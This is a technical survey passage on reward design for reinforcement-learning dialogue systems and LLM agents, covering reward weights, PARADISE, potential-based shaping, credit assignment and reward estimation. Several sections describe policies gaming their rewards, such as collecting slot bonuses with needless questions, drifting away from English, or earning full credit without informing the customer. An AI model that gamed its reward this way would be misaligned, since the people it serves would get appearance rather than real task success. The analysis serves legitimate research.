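Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can affect whether a learner finds that policy. The Q-learners in the study by Zhao, Niu and colleagues adjust a neural network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and their targets, at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Rewards ten times as large make the targets ten times as large, and early in training, when the estimates are near zero, the errors are about ten times as large too. Plain gradient descent then takes steps about ten times as long, which may overshoot. Some training methods, including the one that Casanueva and colleagues used, keep the steps at roughly the same length, so the network's estimates have to move ten times as far and training may take longer. A team that copies a published reward but rescales it may have to retune the learning rate.

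### Weights set by hand

Most designers have chosen these numbers by judgement or habit. Paek calls the reward function perhaps the "most hand-crafted aspect" of the approach and objects that designers almost always set it "by intuition, not data". The objection is serious because reinforcement learning was supposed to replace hand-written rules with principled optimisation. If the best policy depends heavily on a few guessed numbers, some of the guesswork has moved from the rules to the reward.

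One of Paek's concerns is that learned policies are harder to correct. If a customer complains that the system confirms too often, a developer can find and change the rule in a hand-written system, but in a learned system the developer has to work out which change to the reward would remove those confirmations without altering anything else, and then retrain. Paek thinks many developers would do better to write rules they understand. A fixed reward also treats all callers alike, although someone comparing holiday prices may welcome a longer conversation than someone buying a ticket. Paek also considers it unfair to compare learned and hand-written policies by average reward when nobody has tuned the hand-written policy to that reward. This objection applies to the comparison of the Q-learner and the hand-written policy above.

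Three years later, Frampton and Lemon's survey *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2009) found much the same practice. Most earlier work rewarded task completion and short dialogues, with weights set in a "fairly ad hoc manner". Some rewards had more parts. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Levin and colleagues trained a flight-information system whose reward also included penalties for retrieving data and presenting results. The presentation penalty was zero for a short list of flights and rose steeply for longer ones, because long lists are tedious to hear over the phone. Each extra part gives the designer more control over behaviour, but the designer must also guess its weight.

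Paek suggested one remedy, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of people who already do the job well. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, object that recording experts in the system's place is expensive, and that an expert can't demonstrate some choices, such as which speaking style callers will prefer. They instead asked experts to score whole dialogues from −1 to 1, and computed rewards for the individual steps that add up to roughly those scores. In a test on a system that books technicians for telephone faults, the computed rewards came close to the experts' scores. The method still relies on human judgement, but scoring a dialogue is much easier than guessing how a reward weight will affect what a system learns.

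### Weights fitted to user satisfaction

A method for getting the weights from users already existed when Paek wrote. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating dialogue systems in which people use a system and rate their satisfaction. For each dialogue, the evaluator also measures task success and various costs, such as the number of utterances. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

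$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

Here κ is task success, the c_i are the costs, and α and the w_i are the fitted weights. Success is the proportion of details that user and system exchanged correctly, P(A), corrected for the proportion P(E) that they would get right by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

The function N subtracts a measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts seconds, utterances and success on the same scale. To use the result as a reward, a designer has to undo this scaling by dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its measure, which gives a penalty per utterance or per second.

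Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train-timetable systems. System A confirms explicitly ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while system B includes what it understood in its next question. A has higher task success, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66, but its dialogues contain 27 utterances repairing misunderstandings, against about 10 for B. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so B scores higher overall. The formula omits the number of utterances because it correlates almost perfectly with the number of repairs. In this example, satisfaction depends more on avoiding corrections than on getting every detail right, which a designer who guessed the weights might not have expected.

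Real users' satisfaction is harder to predict. The formula in the invented example explains 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Frampton and Lemon describe Walker's 2000 application to ELVIS, a system for reading email over the phone, where the fitted formula explained 39%. The significant predictors were task completion, speech recognition quality, how often users interrupted and how often the system rejected what they had said. Neither the number of turns nor the elapsed time was a significant predictor, although both were candidates in the regression and the usual reward has a cost for every turn.

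Walker then trained a policy on 219 dialogues, using the users' actual ratings rather than the formula's predictions as the reward. Satisfaction was significantly higher than with random choices (p = 0.047), but the test involved only six new users, and it supports training on ratings more than it supports the formula. Rieser and Lemon (2008) provide better evidence for fitted formulas. They derived one from Wizard-of-Oz dialogues. It fitted those dialogues poorly but still predicted the preferences of people who later used the real system.

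El Asri and colleagues report two objections to PARADISE. Larsen argued in 2003 that neither theory nor experiment justifies treating performance as a weighted sum of success and costs. The formula also needs a measure of task success, which a live service often doesn't have. Walker and colleagues themselves warn against applying fitted weights to other systems or tasks.

A more basic danger is that users can rate an assistant highly even when it is often wrong. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), programmers used a language-model assistant to check whether medical-records software met privacy and security requirements. Compared with expert answers, the assistant scored an F1 of 0.38 for judging whether a requirement was met and 0.20 for locating the relevant code, but the programmers rated its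 answers on both points at about 3.3 out of 4 on average.

The PARADISE regression on these dialogues started with 21 possible predictors and kept three:

$$\hat{N}(\text{satisfaction}) = -0.583\,N(\text{words per response}) - 0.485\,N(\text{given data}) + 0.422\,N(\text{proactive turns})$$

"Given data" counts the turns in which someone supplied information. It has a correlation of 0.98 with the total number of turns, so its weight is in effect a turn cost. Task success dropped out of the formula (p = 0.134), though with only 32 dialogues the regression could easily have missed a real effect. A designer who used this formula as a reward would penalise length and give no reward for correct answers. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against doing so, because the resulting system would be no more accurate and its mistakes would be more convincing. PARADISE addresses Paek's complaint about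 missing data, but the data describe what users like, and users can't always tell when an answer is wrong.

### Searching for a balance

Another option is to try many weights and compare the behaviour they produce. This normally requires training a new policy for every setting. Ultes and colleagues avoided that with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the parts of the reward separate. They set the success part to 40 and the turn part to −2, and multiplied each by a weight. Equal weights of 0.5 give the common reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn. They picked new weights at random before each training dialogue and included them in the policy's input, so a single policy learned how to behave under any of them.

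After 3,000 simulated dialogues in each of six domains, the researchers tested the policy with success weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The success rate generally rose with the weight and then levelled off. They picked a weight by hand near the start of the plateau, converted it to the equivalent success reward for a turn cost of 1, and trained an ordinary policy with that reward for 4,000 dialogues. The table compares this policy with one trained on the default reward of 20. The third column applies the exchange-rate formula to each reward.

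| Domain | Chosen success reward | Gain needed per extra turn | Success, default → chosen | Turns, default → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 7.1 points | 88.8% → 86.2% | 6.4 → 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 3.3 points | 75.1% → 79.8% | 8.1 → 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 2.1 points | 62.4% → 65.7% | 8.5 → 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 3.3 points | 66.7% → 69.4% | 8.0 → 8.0 |
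| Televisions | 30 | 3.3 points | 75.7% → 80.5% | 7.4 → 7.4 |
| Laptops | 47 | 2.1 points | 44.6% → 54.6% | 7.5 → 8.7 |

In five of the six domains, policies did better with a success reward above 20. In the laptop domain, where users can specify the most details, success rose by 10 points and dialogues took 1.2 more turns.

Accepting longer dialogues in exchange for more successes can't alone explain these gains. Under the default reward, the laptop policy trained with a success reward of 20 averages 0.446 × 20 − 7.5 = 1.4 points, while the one trained with 47 averages 0.546 × 20 − 8.7 = 2.2. The second policy therefore scores higher even on the reward used to train the first, and the same is true in the other four domains that improved. A fully trained policy could not be beaten on the reward it was trained for, so the default policies had not finished learning. The larger success reward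 probably helped partly by making successes easier to distinguish from failures within a limited number of dialogues.

Results in the Cambridge restaurants domain got worse because the search was misleading. The combined policy seemed to do well with a low success weight, but separately trained policies did not. Ultes and colleagues say a minimum success weight would have prevented the mistake. The search still needed only 3,000 dialogues per domain, compared with 9,000 for nine separate policies. A designer can use the search to see what each balance between success and dialogue length would lead to, but someone still has to decide how many extra turns a success is worth. These experiments involved no real users who could have helped with that decision.

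### Rewarding success and satisfaction together

The same technique can balance success against a direct measure of how well the conversation went. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, used interaction quality, a rating from 1 to 5 that a trained program estimates from the dialogue. Their first reward was

$$R_w = w_{ts} \cdot 20 \cdot \text{success} + w_{iq} \cdot 5\,(\text{quality} - 1) - T$$

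where the two weights add up to 1 and T is the number of turns. Under this formula a pleasant failure can earn points. With a quality weight of 0.4, a failed dialogue of top quality receives 8 points before the turn costs. The second version closes this gap by paying for quality only when the dialogue succeeds. These are its results with simulated users of the Cambridge restaurant system:

| Success weight | Quality weight | Success | Estimated quality | Turns |
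|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 2.75 | 7.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 88% | 2.54 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 87% | 2.31 | 7.5 |

Ultes and Maier chose the middle setting, which kept the full success rate and recovered about half of the available improvement in quality. They also tested which actions the policies chose in 252 artificial dialogue states. Policies trained with more weight on quality confirmed what the user had said more often, while those trained with more weight on success asked for new information in many of the same states. The turn cost was the same throughout, so a policy may rarely confirm because its reward undervalues confirmation rather than because the turn cost is too high.

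The quality gains are less certain than the success rates because the same program estimated quality in both training and testing. It had learned from 200 calls to a Pittsburgh bus-information line, and no human user rated the restaurant dialogues.

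## Should the reward be paid per dialogue, per turn or per word?

The common reward gives its 20 points all at once at the end of the dialogue. Suppose a dialogue runs for twenty turns and fails because the system misheard the area in turn 3 and never checked it. The return is −20, which doesn't identify turn 3 as the source of the failure. Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is called the credit-assignment problem.

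Language-model agents often face it in an extreme form. In the set-up of *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), only the last token of the whole interaction receives a reward, and every earlier token receives zero. Many training methods then spread the result evenly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, gives attempt i the advantage

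$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If three of eight attempts succeed and the rewards are 1 and 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.29 and each failure about −0.77. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) points out that methods of this kind apply the same advantage to every turn of an attempt. Training therefore makes a pointless question more likely if the attempt succeeded, and a good question less likely if a later mistake ruined the attempt.

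Over many dialogues these errors tend to cancel, because good questions turn up more often in successes, but this takes a lot of data. If one question raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, an experimenter would need almost 400 dialogues with it and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. A learner has to evaluate all of its decisions at once. Groups in which every attempt fails provide no learning signal, because every advantage is then zero. With eight attempts per group and a 5% chance of success on each, about two-thirds of groups contain only failures.

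Rewarding intermediate steps speeds up learning, because the policy gets a reward as soon as it asks a useful question. But each added reward is another guess about what helps the user, and a policy may learn to get it without helping. A reward for the final result is closer to what the designer wants.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Suppose a designer adds 2 points to the common reward whenever the system fills a slot. The tourist cares about area, price and food, but the system can also ask about parking and outdoor seating. One policy fills only the three relevant slots and completes the task in four turns. Another fills all five and takes six turns. Both succeed, and there is no discounting.

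| Reward | Four turns, three slots | Six turns, five slots |
|---|---|---|
| Common reward | 16 | 14 |
| With 2 points per filled slot | 22 | 24 |
| With potential-based shaping | 16 | 14 |

The bonus is larger than the turn penalty, so each needless question adds a net point to the return, and the worse dialogue scores higher. If the system can also discard a value and ask for it again, it can keep collecting the bonus until it reaches the turn limit.

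Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that measures how far along the dialogue is in state s. After each turn the system receives an extra reward equal to the change in potential:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Progress earns points and lost progress costs them. Over a dialogue of T turns, the extra rewards add up to

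$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

$$= \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of a finished dialogue to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the table, the potential is twice the number of filled slots, so the system gains 2 points for each slot it fills and loses them all at the end. If the final potential were not zero, the policy would again receive more reward for finishing with extra slots filled.

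Although the extra rewards cancel out, shaping is still useful because it gives the learner information sooner. The ideal potential of a state is the expected return from it under the best policy. In the earlier example, offering the tourist a restaurant at once had a Q-value of 10 and asking about food first had 14, so the ideal potential of that state is 14. With this potential and no discounting, the expected reward for the first turn becomes 10 − 14 = −4 for offering and 14 − 14 = 0 for asking, so the difference shows up immediately. But these expected returns are what the learner is trying to find, so the designer has to estimate them. A poor estimate may slow learning down, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

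### Early experiments with shaping

In *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) estimated a potential from scored dialogues. Their restaurant system had three slots, each empty, filled or confirmed. They simulated 600 dialogues with random actions and scored each one by adding 0.25 points for each right slot and subtracting 3 for each empty slot, 0.75 for each wrong one and 0.015 for each turn. They then trained policies on these dialogues with three rewards and tested each policy on 200 new simulated dialogues.

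| Reward used in training | Average score | Turns | Slots confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score paid at the end | 0.007 ± 0.10 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| Step rewards fitted to add up to the score | 0.062 ± 0.10 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Shaping with an estimated potential | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 11.6 | 3 |

Under this formula, a wrong value instead of a right one lowers the score by a full point, as much as 67 extra turns would, so confirming is nearly always worthwhile. Only the policy trained with shaping learned to confirm all three slots. Training on 2,300 dialogues instead of 600 raised the score of the policy trained with the final reward to 0.04 and left the shaped policy's at 0.13. The 95% confidence intervals in the table overlap, so the evidence for an advantage from shaping is suggestive at best.

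The shaping reward in this experiment also lacks the full guarantee, because it replaced the final score instead of being added to it. A dialogue's total reward estimated the average score of dialogues that ended in the same state. These totals ranked other simulated dialogues similarly, but not identically, to the true scores, with a correlation of 0.81.

In *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) kept the common reward and added shaping to it. They warn that spreading dialogue ratings over individual steps changes the reward and therefore the best policy. The shaping potential came from a neural network that takes the belief state, the latest user and system actions and the turn number, and outputs a number at each turn. They trained it on 18,000 simulated dialogues so that the numbers from each dialogue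 added up to its return. The network never needed the user's goal.

With simulated users, policies learned faster with this shaping than with either the common reward alone or a hand-written potential that did rely on the user's goal. Su and colleagues then trained policies from scratch with paid participants, using 400 dialogues for each. The shaped policies again improved faster early on, averaged over three policies per condition. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator that supplied the network's training data could have trained the policy directly, so the saving is smaller than it looks. They hoped that a network trained in one domain would work in others but had not yet tested this.

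Some current systems use the same arithmetic. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains one model to search for evidence and another to answer from it. After each search, the answering model tries to answer the question, and the searcher's reward is the change in score since the previous turn. These changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so useless searches don't raise the total.

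This protection depends on crediting each action with all the rewards that follow it. *CM2* (2026), which rewards tool-using agents for items on a checklist, computes one advantage for the whole dialogue and another for each turn, by comparing the turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in other attempts. The per-turn advantage gives no credit to a question that receives no reward itself but makes a later step possible. The whole-dialogue advantage can supply some of that missing credit.

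### Acts, latent codes and words

Credit assignment also gets harder when each word, rather than each turn, counts as an action. The restaurant system of Su and colleagues chose one of 20 actions per turn, while a model that generates text chooses each word from a vocabulary of thousands. For a dialogue of T turns with U words per reply, the model therefore makes T × U decisions instead of T. With 20 replies of 15 words, 300 decisions share one result.

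Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, ran into the problems this causes. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls between them by exchanging messages. Each agent had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They then trained it by reinforcement learning against a copy of the imitation model. After each negotiation, every word the agent had written received credit in proportion to

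$$\gamma^{T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where r is the agent's score, μ is the running average of past scores, and T − t is the number of words from that point to the end. With γ = 0.95, a word 20 places from the end received 36% of the credit of the last one.

This reward depends only on the deal, not on the quality of the English. If an agent wins all the hats with a garbled message, training makes every garbled word more likely. The same network chooses what to demand and how to phrase it, so an update meant to improve its bargaining can also change its grammar. When Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn, the agents' messages drifted away from human language because nothing in the reward favored English. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze the partner and followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on human dialogues.

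Average scores rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the imitation model but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, because the share of negotiations with people that ended in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. The agent had learned to press a partner that gave in easily, and people were more willing to walk away. Its perplexity on human messages, which measures how poorly a model predicts them, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that this need not mean worse English, since an agent with a different bargaining strategy will also say different things.

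Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, separated the choice of what to say from the wording. One part of their network, the encoder, reads the conversation c and picks a latent action z, a code whose meaning the network works out for itself. Another part, the decoder, turns the code into a reply x:

$$p(x \mid c) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid c)$$

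The code can consist of several variables with a fixed number of values, so three variables with ten values each would give 1,000 possible actions. The policy makes one decision per turn, as a classic system does, but nobody has to write a list of dialogue acts. The encoder and decoder first learn from recorded conversations. Reinforcement learning then changes only the encoder, so the reward can't damage the decoder's English. However, the policy is limited to replies that the decoder has already learned to produce.

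To compare methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues recorded reward and perplexity throughout training, then plotted the highest reward each model reached within a given perplexity limit. A model that gains reward by abandoning normal language does poorly on this curve unless the perplexity limit is loose. They found that latent actions worked much better than word-level learning and avoided its incomprehensible output. On MultiWOZ, the success rate was 18.2 percentage points above the previous best, although it was measured by inserting replies into recorded conversations, not by testing with live users.

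A code learned this way may describe the preceding conversation more than the reply. In *LAVA*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) therefore also trained the codes to reconstruct replies, which further raised success on MultiWOZ. They add that latent actions remain hard to interpret and control. A developer who reads request(food) in a log knows what it means, but can't tell what a string of learned code values means.

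### Guiding each word

Most language-model agents have gone back to choosing word by word. Pretraining gives them much stronger language to start from, and many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty has the same purpose as the supervised updates in *Deal or No Deal?*.

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, went further and computed a reward as each token appeared. When the model writes a reply, the reward depends on which of the requested details it has included so far. If S is the set of details the user wants and Ŝ is the set the model has given, the reward is

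$$R_g = \frac{|S \cap \hat S|}{|S|}\,\exp\!\left(-\beta\,\frac{|S \setminus \hat S|}{|S|}\right)$$

If β is 1 and the user wants a phone number and a postcode, the reward is 0 at first, about 0.30 once the model has given one, and 1 once it has given both. A similar reward applies to the slots the model fills from the user's message.

The larger of the two models reached 92.4% success on MultiWOZ, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier system in the comparison. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the human replies, was 17.2, compared with 19.3 for that system. A good reply can differ from the human one in many harmless ways, so a lower BLEU score is weak evidence of worse language. A clearer weakness is that the formula, like the usual MultiWOZ success test, does not penalize unwanted details.

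### Emotion by the turn, success by the dialogue

Some rewards naturally belong to different time scales. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes LUSTER, a system whose reward combines the user's immediate emotional reaction with the eventual success of the task.

At each turn, LUSTER writes several possible replies to the same conversation. A simulated user reacts to each, and the reaction scores +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. A reply's emotion reward is its score relative to the alternatives, so a reply to an already angry customer can still score well. For task success, two other networks estimate the expected return before and after the system chooses its reply. The difference is the reply's advantage, which is the same quantity that ideal shaping would provide. Training uses a weighted sum of the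 emotion and success signals.

Feng and colleagues tested the parts separately, with 3,000 simulated dialogues for each version. Sentiment is the user's average emotion on a scale from −1 to 1, and a concept error is a detail that the system left out of its wording or made up. The first row shows the system after it had learned by imitation to recognise emotions, but before any reinforcement learning.

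| Reward | Success, Llama | Sentiment, Llama | Concept errors, Llama | Success, Phi | Sentiment, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% | 51.2% | 0.316 |

Training Llama, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the emotion reward alone made simulated users happier, but the system completed fewer of their tasks and got more details wrong. The same reward raised both success and sentiment with Microsoft's Phi. Feng and colleagues suspect that models exploit the emotion signal differently, so a designer can't assume that an intermediate reward harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

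Using both rewards gave each model its highest success rate, but the lead over the success reward alone was 1.1 points for Llama and 0.4 for Phi, which could be chance. The clearer benefit of combining them was that the success reward removed the damage done by the emotion reward in Llama. Paid participants also rated the full system slightly higher for perceived success than a version without emotion training or reinforcement learning (90.9% against 87.8%), but with about 100 ratings each, that gap could also be chance. The systems differed more in how often they used clarification, which appeared in 72.7% of the full system's logs and 53.1% of the other's.

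### One verdict at the end

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise, with no intermediate rewards. Other researchers had rewarded tool-using agents for correct formatting, for choosing the expected tool or for calls that ran without errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue that such rewards discourage experimentation and that an agent can collect them without solving the customer's problem.

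They trained models on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the customer and eight attempts per task. Before that, the models imitated about 2,000 example conversations. These are the success rates of the 32-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench:

| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Imitation only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
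| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% |
| Both | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

A single final reward can train a capable agent. The gains are largest in retail and airline, the two domains it trained on. In telecom, which was new to it, imitation learning lowered performance, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level.

The experiment doesn't test the argument about reward hacking, because none of the versions received an intermediate reward. A final reward leaves fewer things to exploit, but its success criterion can still have gaps. The original τ-bench requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items are in stock. Zhao, Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement because it got in the way of learning to use the tools. An agent that looks up the stock and never tells the customer can therefore earn the full reward.

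### Does credit for single turns help?

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on tasks with simulated users, including travel planning, guessing games and a version of τ-bench. These tasks award points for progress during the conversation. Giving each turn only the points it earned made training collapse, because most turns earned nothing. In a guessing game, a good question narrows the options without earning points, so this scheme gives it no credit.

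The remaining versions differed in how they credited single turns and how they scored the whole conversation. The best one credited all turns equally and discounted points earned later. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.565 across eight environments. Removing the discount lowered this to 0.508, while the other ways of crediting turns gave 0.534 and 0.554. The pattern was similar with a 4-billion-parameter model. Qian and colleagues conclude that the score for the whole conversation matters more than distinctions between turns. Since there was no penalty per turn, the discount was the only incentive to make progress quickly, which may explain much of its benefit.

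The ranking doesn't hold in every case. On the 165 customer-service tasks, the larger model completed 30 with the discount and 35 without it, while the smaller one completed 33 with it and 22 without.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They train a second model to predict a conversation's final score and use it to estimate how much each turn contributed. In the normalised version, turn k receives a share of the final score R:

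$$r_k = w_k R, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The shares always add up to R, so extra turns don't create extra reward. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the score, using a 3-billion-parameter model and simulated users. The policy-gradient method, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, is the same throughout.

| Credit for the final score | Maths tutoring (accuracy) | Document writing (BLEU) | Medical advice (diagnosis score) |
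|---|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole conversation | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares for each turn | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language-model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Learned credit for each token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Learned shares for each turn | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Learned shares of the reward did best on all three tasks. Credit for single tokens kept shifting during training, even for the same words in the same conversation, and on medical advice it did worse than leaving the reward undivided. Three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 tutoring, writing or medical conversations, and the normalised version of the learned shares matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 for random picks.

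These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Qian and colleagues tested simple formulas for crediting turns, and they suggest that learned credit might do better. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from giving turns random shares of the reward either, so dividing a reward among turns seems to help only if the division reflects what each turn contributed.

The disagreement with MUA-RL is harder to settle because Wang and colleagues did not train on customer-service tasks with a database, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues did not try learned credit. LUSTER's results with Llama suggest that an intermediate reward can pull a policy away from the task, but LUSTER's intermediate reward measured something other than success. Learned shares divide the success score itself, so they carry less of that risk, though any fault in the score carries over to them.

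## Where does the reward come from when the user's goal is unknown?

In the laboratory, a program can award the 20 points for success because it has the user's written goal. When a real caller asks for a restaurant, only the caller knows the goal. *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2014) explains why the system's own records are a poor substitute for that goal. A restaurant system can count the slots that the caller confirmed, but this is only a rough measure of success. In tests of an appointment-booking system, some users accepted appointments at times their instructions listed as busy. The researchers could count these bookings as failures only because they had the instructions.

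Because a live system doesn't know the user's goal, it has to learn from an estimate of success. Most methods of estimating success rely on earlier dialogues, so faults in those dialogues or their labels can carry over to the policy.

### Predicting success from the dialogue

One option is to train a network on dialogues with known outcomes and use its predictions as the reward. In their 2015 experiment on learning from real users, Su and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which processes a dialogue turn by turn and keeps a running summary. It took the same inputs at each turn as their shaping network and, after the last turn, output a probability of success. If this was above 0.5, the policy received 20 points, minus the usual penalty for each turn.

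The network was trained on 18,000 dialogues with a simulated user. A program had labelled each dialogue by comparing its result with the user's goal, but the network was given only the dialogue and the label. The simulated user states every constraint in its goal and requests every detail, so meeting the goal is the same as doing what the user asked. Su and colleagues therefore expected the network to label real dialogues by what the user asked for. It labelled more than 93% of new simulated dialogues correctly.

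They then trained policies from scratch with paid participants, using 500 dialogues for each. The baseline system knew the assigned goals and learned only from dialogues where the goal check agreed with the participant's verdict. In 600 further dialogues, half with each system, participants gave these ratings (± one standard error):

| Reward used in training | Dialogues rated successful | Quality (0 to 5) |
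|---|---|---|
| Goal check, filtered by participants' verdicts | 84.9% ± 2.2 | 3.77 ± 0.09 |
| Success predictor | 89.5% ± 1.7 | 3.94 ± 0.07 |

The 4.6-point gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the predictor did worse than the baseline. The predictor also worked without the user's goal and, unlike the baseline, could use every dialogue.

The main risk is that real conversations differ from the simulated ones. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, found that simulated failures mostly ran to the 30-turn limit, whereas people gave up whenever they lost patience. A predictor trained on the simulated dialogues might learn to treat short dialogues as successful. It would then award 20 points when an annoyed caller hangs up after six turns, and the per-turn penalty would make that call score higher than a slower success. The predictor's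 success labels come from stored dialogues, and assigning them still required someone to know the user's goal.

El Asri and colleagues estimate Q-values twice from the same scored dialogues, once with task completion recorded in the final state and once without it. They then add the difference to the reward for each action, so an action that tended to lead to completion gets a higher reward even when the live system can't observe completion. In a simulated restaurant domain, the adjusted reward ranked new dialogues slightly more accurately, raising the correlation with the true scores from 0.85 to 0.87. The adjustment helped only when there were more than about 300 scored dialogues.

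### Asking users only when unsure

Users can supply the labels themselves, but many hang up as soon as they have their information, and some are too polite to report a failure. Su, Gašić and Young therefore built a system that asks for a rating only when it can't predict what the user would say with enough confidence.

It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of a new dialogue from the ratings of similar ones and also measures its own uncertainty. To make dialogues of different lengths comparable, a neural network first compresses each one into a fixed list of numbers. The network learns to do this by reconstructing dialogues from their compressed form, which requires no success labels. The predicted probability of success is

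$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where μ is the model's estimate (positive for success), σ² is its uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After the first 50 dialogues, the system asks only if this probability is between 15% and 85%. With μ = 2 and no uncertainty, the probability is 97.7%, so the system doesn't ask. With μ = 2 and σ² = 4, because it has seen few similar dialogues, the probability is 81.4%, so it asks.

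When the system asks the user for a rating, the answer becomes the reward and a new training example. Otherwise, the model's prediction serves as the reward. The model also allows for mistaken ratings, so one odd rating among many similar dialogues has little effect.

Su and colleagues trained three policies this way, with 850 live dialogues each. The system asked for a rating in 454 of the 2,550 dialogues and skipped the question in the other 82%. Between dialogues 500 and 850, users rated 90.9% of its dialogues successful, against 87.1% for a system that asked every user and treated every answer as correct (p < 0.05). Su and colleagues attribute the difference to their system allowing for mistaken answers.

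The model was much worse at recognising failures than successes. In the 2,096 dialogues where the system didn't ask, users reported 204 failures, and the model recognised only 52% of them. The policy therefore received the success reward for about 98 failed dialogues. These were only 5% of all the dialogues but almost half of the failures, which matter most for training the policy. Such mistakes may persist, because the system never asks about a failure that the model confidently classifies as a success. Asking users about a small random sample of those dialogues would help to expose them.

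This method relies less on a corpus than a success predictor does. The network that compresses the dialogues learns from earlier ones, but the system's current users provide the ratings.

### Rewarding the quality of the interaction

Even when the user's goal is unknown, a system can record how often it repeats a question or fails to recognise an answer. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) used such signs to estimate interaction quality, the 1-to-5 rating that Ultes and Maier later combined with task success. The reward uses their formula with all the weight on quality. Before turn penalties are subtracted, the top rating earns 20 points, the same as task success, and the lowest earns none.

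The training data are the same 200 Pittsburgh bus calls. Three experts rated call quality at each of the 4,885 turns, and the median rating became the label. The estimator is a recurrent network that takes as input the speech recogniser's status and confidence, whether the system repeated its question, and whether the system was asking, confirming or informing.

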